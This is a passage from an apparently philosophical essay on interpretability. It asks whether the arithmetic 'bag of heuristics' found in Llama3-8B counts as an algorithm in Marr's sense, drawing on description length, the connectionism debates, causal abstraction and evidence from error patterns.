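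The two sides of this trade-off resemble the two terms of description length, with the shortfall in the guarantee corresponding to the errors. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) endorses the approach because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. The paper also cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the approach.

Bags of heuristics would be hard to handle in this way. A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out, and Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors add up quickly. Suppose we use labels to estimate how much each of 3,200 neurons contributes to a logit, and each estimate is off by up to 0.01. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the total error will typically be about 0.6 or less. But a proof has to allow for a total error of 32, which would be much larger than most differences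 between the logits of candidate answers. The lack of a short proof is therefore only weak evidence that a bag has no good summary.

### Whose language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. "Remainder after division by 8" is short only for someone who has the concept of a remainder. A critic could invent a language in which a single word names the scrambled bag of 29 heuristics, and then claim that the bag is the simplest algorithm.

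Dennett anticipates this move. His six frames could be called A to F, and "F" is much shorter than 900 bits, but a system with a name for every possible frame would need names up to 900 bits long. The invented word doesn't shorten the description either, because the dictionary that defines it has to contain the 29,000 bits. More generally, translating a description from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most the length of a translator, which is fixed and trivial compared with a million-entry table. That length could matter when two descriptions are as close as Jones's and Brown's were for Llama3-8B, and then the fair course is to choose the language before looking at the system.

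Another problem is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Researchers can show that a bag of heuristics has a short summary by finding one, but they generally can't show that none exists. So the claim that a language model's heuristics are their own shortest description can only mean that nobody has found a shorter one yet.

### Short and wrong

A brief description can also be false. Language models represent the months in a circle, in calendar order, and small networks are known to do modular addition by rotating around circles. The obvious hypothesis is therefore that a model works out "six months after August" by starting at August and moving halfway round the circle. This hypothesis is simple and gives the right answer.

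Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. At the layer where the two numbers combine, they could not find the circle of months at the final position. When they copied activations from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave numbers and never months. For many questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it gave the right sum, 30, after the copying, so the original error was presumably in the conversion. Under the circular hypothesis, all these results would have to be exceptions.

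If the data include interventions, a wrong description is no longer short, because its errors count towards its length. This is a good reply, but it makes the test depend on which interventions researchers have tried. Before anyone copied activations between months and numbers, the circular hypothesis would have given the shortest description.

### Long and right

Software that calculates income tax contains thousands of rules that have little in common, because legislators wrote them at different times for different reasons. The software may have no short summary, but nobody doubts that it runs an algorithm.

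One reply is that the proposal requires only relative brevity. The tax program is long, but a table of every possible tax return would be far longer, so the program passes. But the scrambled bag can be longer than the lookup table it replaces, and a programmer could still write it out and run it. Like the table, it would have representations and a procedure but explain little. Compression therefore seems a better test of how much an algorithm explains than of whether there is one.

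The bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B may score fairly well on compression. Each of its neurons has about 12,000 weights, so at 16 bits per weight, listing the 3,200 neurons takes about 630 million bits. The labels and vote strengths took about 93,000 bits, which is roughly a seven-thousandth of that list and a ninth of the 840,000-bit table of the model's answers. But the labels need not fit closely, and some neurons have none. Nobody has measured how many bits it would take to correct the resulting errors. If the corrections took more than about 750,000 bits, the labelled bag would be a longer description of the model's answers than the table.

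## Whether a bag of heuristics describes only the implementation

Someone could accept that a bag of heuristics has representations, a procedure and a fairly short description, and still place it at Marr's lowest level. The argument goes like this:

1. An algorithmic description leaves out the particular hardware.
2. Researchers describe a bag of heuristics neuron by neuron.
3. A list of neurons and their effects describes hardware.
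4. So a bag of heuristics belongs to the implementation level.

Marr thought that an algorithmic description leaves out the hardware, but he accepted that hardware influences the choice of algorithm. A procedure can therefore suit a transformer's neurons and still be an algorithm. The premises about neurons are more doubtful.

### Lists of neurons and lists of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues found the bag of heuristics by examining neurons, but we can state its rules without mentioning neurons. For example, when Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, we can say that neuron 12,439 in layer 24 becomes highly active, or that the numbers between 150 and 180 get extra support because the result lies in that range. If an engineer swapped this neuron with another in the same layer and moved their connections with them, the model would give exactly the same answers. The statement about the range would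 still be true, but the one about neuron 12,439 would probably become false.

One neuron can match several rules and several neurons can match one rule, so the rules aren't just new names for the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also treated each rule as a unit in one of their ablation experiments.

If the rules belong to an algorithm, different machinery should be able to run them. A clerk with pencil and paper can run the toy bag that adds two digits. For the rules in language models, the evidence is that Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in four networks that don't all compute a neuron's activation in the same way. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the two Llama models, it then multiplies the result by another weighted total of the same inputs. The neurons that produce the answer also start at different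 depths, at layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B. In all four models, the researchers could use heuristic types to identify which neurons a particular sum depended on.

This evidence is limited. All four networks are transformers whose rules run on MLP neurons, so their implementations don't vary much. Nikankin and colleagues report ablating one rule at a time only for Llama3-8B. GPT-J got 23 per cent of additions and 9 per cent of subtractions right, so its bag of heuristics is at best a poor version of the same procedure. The models share types of rule, such as ranges and remainders, but not necessarily the individual rules or how much each one contributes to the answer, so their algorithms are probably similar rather than identical.

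### What counts as hardware

Marr's lowest level concerns physical realization. Read literally, it covers the processors that run a model, so even a bare list of the model's neurons lies above it. An artificial neuron is a number that a program calculates. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on an Nvidia L40 graphics processor. If they had used an Nvidia A100 instead, different physical circuits would have done the calculations, but neuron 12,439 would have had the same activation, apart from rounding. The word "neuron" makes this distinction easy to miss, because neurons in a brain are the hardware.

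A critic can reply, following McClamrock, that software can also be an implementation, because one program can carry out the basic operations of another. This is a good reply, but the critic must then name the algorithm that the bag implements. A wheel that advances by one notch is part of a cash register's implementation because it carries out a step of the carrying rule. The critic likewise needs an algorithm with a step that the rule for results from 150 to 180 carries out. Addition doesn't qualify, because it is the function and not a procedure for computing it.

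Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that jointly encode a sum's position on several circles. One could call residue arithmetic the algorithm and these neurons' separate rules its implementation. The thousands of other neurons still lack a comparable account.

Marr once put a level of mechanisms between hardware and algorithm, in a four-level scheme that he also set out with Tomaso Poggio. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) lists the levels from the bottom up as basic components, such as transistors, neurons and synapses; mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories; algorithms; and the theory of the computation. Hardware strongly influences which mechanisms are available, and these influence the choice of algorithm. In his Fourier example, fast digital memory, adders and multipliers favour the serial method, while a laser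 and photographic plates favour the optical one.

Marr had dropped the extra level by the time of *Vision*, but it is useful for describing a transformer. One of the mechanisms on his list is a memory accessed by content, which returns a stored item when the input resembles a stored key. Nikankin and colleagues describe MLP neurons this way. A neuron's input weights act as a key, and the better the input matches the key, the more strongly the neuron adds its value vector to the output. Every MLP in the model does this on every prompt, so matching keys and adding values is a mechanism, while the particular keys and values that produce sums belong to the algorithm. This division also explains why a bag of heuristics looks so much like machinery, because the network combines its neurons' outputs the same way for every task.

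Many of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B are unique to that operation. They look more like parts of a particular method than general-purpose components such as adders, which engineers use in many different procedures. This weakens the objection that a detector for results from 150 to 180 is itself a mechanism, like an adder.

### Broadbent against Rumelhart and McClelland

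The 1985 dispute that McClamrock considered pointless was about models of memory. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a distributed model, in which many simple units jointly hold each memory and the same units take part in many memories. One rival was John Morton's logogen model, which gives each word its own unit for collecting evidence that the word is present. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, report that Donald Broadbent agreed that memory is probably distributed but thought this mattered only at the level of physiological implementation. He thought psychological theories belonged at the computational level.

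Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had overlooked Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Their model specified how a system represents, stores and retrieves information, so it was a rival to the logogen model at that level. Broadbent had also argued that systems with localized storage can compute anything that distributed systems can. Rumelhart and McClelland considered this kind of equivalence too weak to settle the matter. Two sorting methods can produce the same sorted lists even if the running time of one grows exponentially with the length of the list and that of the other grows far more slowly.

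Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that many of their critics were thinking of programming languages. On this view, a traditional psychological model is like a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and a distributed model is like the assembly code that a compiler produces from it, so studying the assembly code would seem a waste of effort. But Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the two are sure to match exactly only if someone wrote the program in Pascal and compiled it. A programmer who works directly in assembly code can write programs that don't correspond to any Pascal program.

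Llama3-8B resembles a program written directly in assembly code, because training adjusted its weights without starting from a higher-level program for addition. Sun and Toneva, by contrast, chose a sorting or duplicate-finding algorithm before hard-coding their networks, so a list of the neurons in one of those networks would describe the implementation of a known algorithm. Given this difference, we can't presume that Llama3-8B must have a higher-level program, though it may.

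Rumelhart and McClelland preferred an analogy from physics, which they credited to Paul Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics and quantum field theory make the same predictions over a wide range of cases. Newton's theory is often easier to use, and physicists understand when it fails. Rumelhart and McClelland regarded logogens and prototypes as approximations of the same kind to what happens in a distributed system. In the logogen model, a word must have a whole number of logogens, whereas a distributed model can contain the equivalent of half a logogen.

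"Llama3-8B adds" is also an approximation, but it is less useful than Newton's because it doesn't indicate which 3 per cent of additions the model will get wrong. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the algorithmic level might contain many sublevels. If so, the circles and the individual rules could both belong to it, and neither would have to be classed as hardware.

### The charge of "mere implementation"

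In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They argued that connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, is a theory of implementation and therefore irrelevant to psychological explanation. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that connectionism is implementational but denied that this makes it irrelevant.

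Chater and Oaksford's reply depends on an ambiguity in the claim that cognition is independent of its implementation. The claim could mean that we can specify a cognitive process formally without mentioning what runs it, as we can with a PROLOG program. It could also mean that the implementation has no effect on higher-level processes, which is absurd, because the implementation affects speed, reliability and the consequences of damage. They say that even if the first reading is true, implementation still matters to explanation.

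One of their examples is an addition algorithm that moves 1 at a time from the second number to the first until the second reaches 0. It needs a million rounds to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000. Most people can do that sum in less than a second, but the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had estimated that neurons are too slow to carry out more than about 100 successive steps in that time. The speed of neurons therefore rules out this algorithm, even though it is correct. A transformer has a similar limit. Llama3-8B has 32 layers and gives each answer as a single token, so it can't add 300 by making 300 successive additions of 1.

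Chater and Oaksford accepted that a network can explain a great deal and still be an implementation. Their position suggests that critics gain less than they might hope by calling a bag of heuristics an implementation, since the heuristics could still explain why Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong. It also suggests that explaining those errors wouldn't be enough to place the bag at the algorithmic level. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had a particular kind of higher-level system in mind, a classical one that operates on symbols. A critic who calls the bag an implementation has to supply the corresponding higher-level account of how Llama3-8B adds.

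### A test with interventions

Causal abstraction is a more exact way than the analogies used so far to test whether a simple description captures what a network does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares deep learning models to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The remedy is to check that interventions on the network have the effects that the simpler description predicts.

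A causal model, in this theory, is a set of variables with a rule for working out each one from others. Geiger and colleagues use the following condition to relate two such models:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

- $L$ is the low-level model, for example a network with one variable for each neuron, and $H$ is the simpler, high-level model.
- $i$ is an intervention on the low-level model, such as setting certain neurons to zero. $L_i$ is the low-level model after this change.
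- $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all of a model's variables when it runs.
- $\tau$ translates the low-level values into high-level ones.
- $\omega$ translates the low-level intervention into a high-level one, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the high-level model after that change.

The equation requires two procedures to give the same result for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention and run the simpler model.

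Suppose someone builds a network to run the toy bag, with two neurons for each of its nine heuristics. The high-level model has variables for the two digits, the vote totals, the answer and whether each heuristic fires. They then run the network on 7 + 8, but give the four parity neurons the activations they have on 6 + 8. In the high-level model, this turns the heuristic for odd results off and the one for even results on. The other votes still favour multiples of 5 and numbers from 10 to 18, so the winner should be 10. A carrying algorithm has no variable for parity. The nearest equivalent would be to copy the last digit from 6 + 8, which would give 14. If the network outputs 10, the bag has correctly predicted the effect of the swap, which a carrying algorithm would probably have failed to do.

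Researchers could build a similar model of Llama3-8B, with one variable for each rule and a vote for each candidate answer. The simplest kind of translation, which Geiger and colleagues call a constructive abstraction, assigns each high-level variable a group of neurons, and no two groups can share a neuron. Nikankin and colleagues' labels don't yet meet this condition, because one neuron can match several rules. To meet it, researchers could create a separate variable for each combination of labels, which would make the model longer, or redescribe the neurons before grouping them.

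Geiger and colleagues describe a network that needed such a redescription. It had learned to compare two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. No groups of neurons in the network corresponded to these checks. Researchers found the checks only after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which replaces individual neurons with variables that each combine several neurons. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of reversible redescription a translation.

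To confirm the high-level model of Llama3-8B, researchers would have to switch rules off, switch them on where they don't apply, and copy their activations from one sum to another, separately and in combination. Each time, they would have to check that the model predicts the network's new answer. A common measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of copying experiments in which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts.

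The published ablations cover only part of this. When Nikankin and colleagues set a rule's neurons to zero, they switched off one variable in the high-level model, but they predicted only where the damage would be worse, not which answer the model would give instead. They didn't switch on rules in cases where those rules don't apply. Ablating many relevant neurons at once showed that those neurons matter to the sum, but they would also matter if they contributed by some method other than voting. Nikankin and colleagues did copy individual neurons' activations from one prompt to another, but only to find the important neurons, before they had any rules to test. Feucht and colleagues came closer with their two parity neurons, because ablating them shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as expected if the neurons were voting.

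### What the test can't settle

A description can pass this test without being algorithmic. If $H$ is the network itself, and $\tau$ and $\omega$ leave everything unchanged, the two sides of the equation are identical, so a complete list of neurons and weights passes perfectly. The test can therefore show that a bag is true of a network, but not that it is at Marr's middle level. For that, the high-level model also has to leave something out. A model with one variable for each rule leaves out which neurons carry out the rule and how the computation is divided among them.

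It can also be too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input from every other.
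- In every layer, some pattern of activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in a suitable order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if a layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute what the algorithm would do with that input, then choose activations that make the network give the matching output. The network then seems to implement the algorithm even though the translation is computing it.

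Sutter and colleagues also tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order of the two names and chooses accordingly. With flexible translations, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Most of these attempts succeeded, although Geiger and colleagues give the impression that such translations were very hard to learn. When the translations could only rotate the activations, the match improved during training along with the model's own performance, and it came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

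By the same reasoning, someone could probably use a flexible translation to fit the carrying rule to Llama3-8B, although the match would have to exclude the model's mistakes or add them as exceptions, since the carrying rule doesn't make them. A bag of heuristics has an advantage because its translation reads individual neurons or small groups of them, and Sutter and colleagues treat reading neurons directly as the least flexible option. This closeness to the neurons prevents the match from being trivial, even though it also made the bag look like a description of hardware.

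Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still define implementation by causal abstraction. They say that if any translation is allowed, a network does implement all these algorithms, in the minimal sense that the translation gives perfect control over it. But they deny that every such claim explains much. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down, if the arrows feed into the same check. An explanation can make such predictions possible only if its variables are native to how the system works.

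One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this response. When they trained a flexible translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A bag of heuristics could be tested in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons using numbers up to 300, but Llama3-8B encodes every number up to 1,000 as one token. If the rules are native to the model, the same labels should help to predict what happens when it adds 412 and 389. This is a reasonable standard for a good explanation, but it doesn't decide whether a bag is an algorithm, since Geiger and colleagues allow that a network can implement an algorithm without that fact explaining much.

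### Different algorithms fail differently

Marr expected different algorithms for the same task to fail in different ways. Rumelhart and McClelland likewise assign to the algorithmic level questions such as which problems are hard, how long they take and how performance degrades under noise. If a bag of heuristics only implemented the carrying rule, its errors should look like errors in carrying, apart from those caused by faults in the machinery.

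The bag of 29 remainder heuristics makes different errors from column addition. On 347 + 586, it gives four votes to 933. If the heuristics for division by 5 fail, 933 ties with 429, 1,437 and 1,941, which leave the same remainders when divided by 7, 8 and 9. A clerk who adds column by column and forgets one carry will answer 923 or 833. No single slip in carrying or in adding a column changes the total by 504, the gap between consecutive tied candidates.

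The two methods also differ in which sums are hard. With carrying, 222 + 333, which needs no carries, is easier than 278 + 277, which needs two, though both total 555. If a bag's conditions depend only on the result, the same heuristics fire for both sums, so it should get both right or both wrong. Llama3-8B probably won't follow this pattern, because some of its heuristics respond to the separate numbers and some fail to fire when they should. Checking whether the result has a certain property could also involve something like carrying, which would make 278 + 277 harder again.

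Ablating a heuristic for results from 150 to 180 should mainly harm sums in that range, whereas the carrying rule has no step specific to that range. But the effects of damage may not tell us about the algorithm, since Chater and Oaksford count them among the things that depend on implementation. A sensible compromise is to treat the errors as evidence about the algorithm if the heuristics are enough to predict them, and as evidence about the implementation if the prediction also requires knowing which neurons share a layer.

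Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models, unlike people, use simple heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms in parallel. They recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task instead of ranking the model as a whole. Llama3-8B's errors could therefore come from a mixture of compact circles and unrelated rules, and might not fit any single algorithm neatly.

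The errors an intact model makes are the best evidence, because no experimenter caused them. Llama3-8B gives the wrong answer to about 2,700 of the 90,601 additions of two numbers up to 300. Researchers could calculate the labelled bag's highest-scoring answer to each of these sums and count how often it matches the model's mistake. An answer that is wrong by exactly 10 could come from either a forgotten carry or a bag. A bag can produce it because it still has the right last digit, parity and remainder after division by 5. Forgotten carries always make the answer too small, and they can't occur in sums such as 222 + 333. If the model answered 565 to that sum about as often as it made similar mistakes on sums with carries, a bag could explain the error but a forgotten carry could not.
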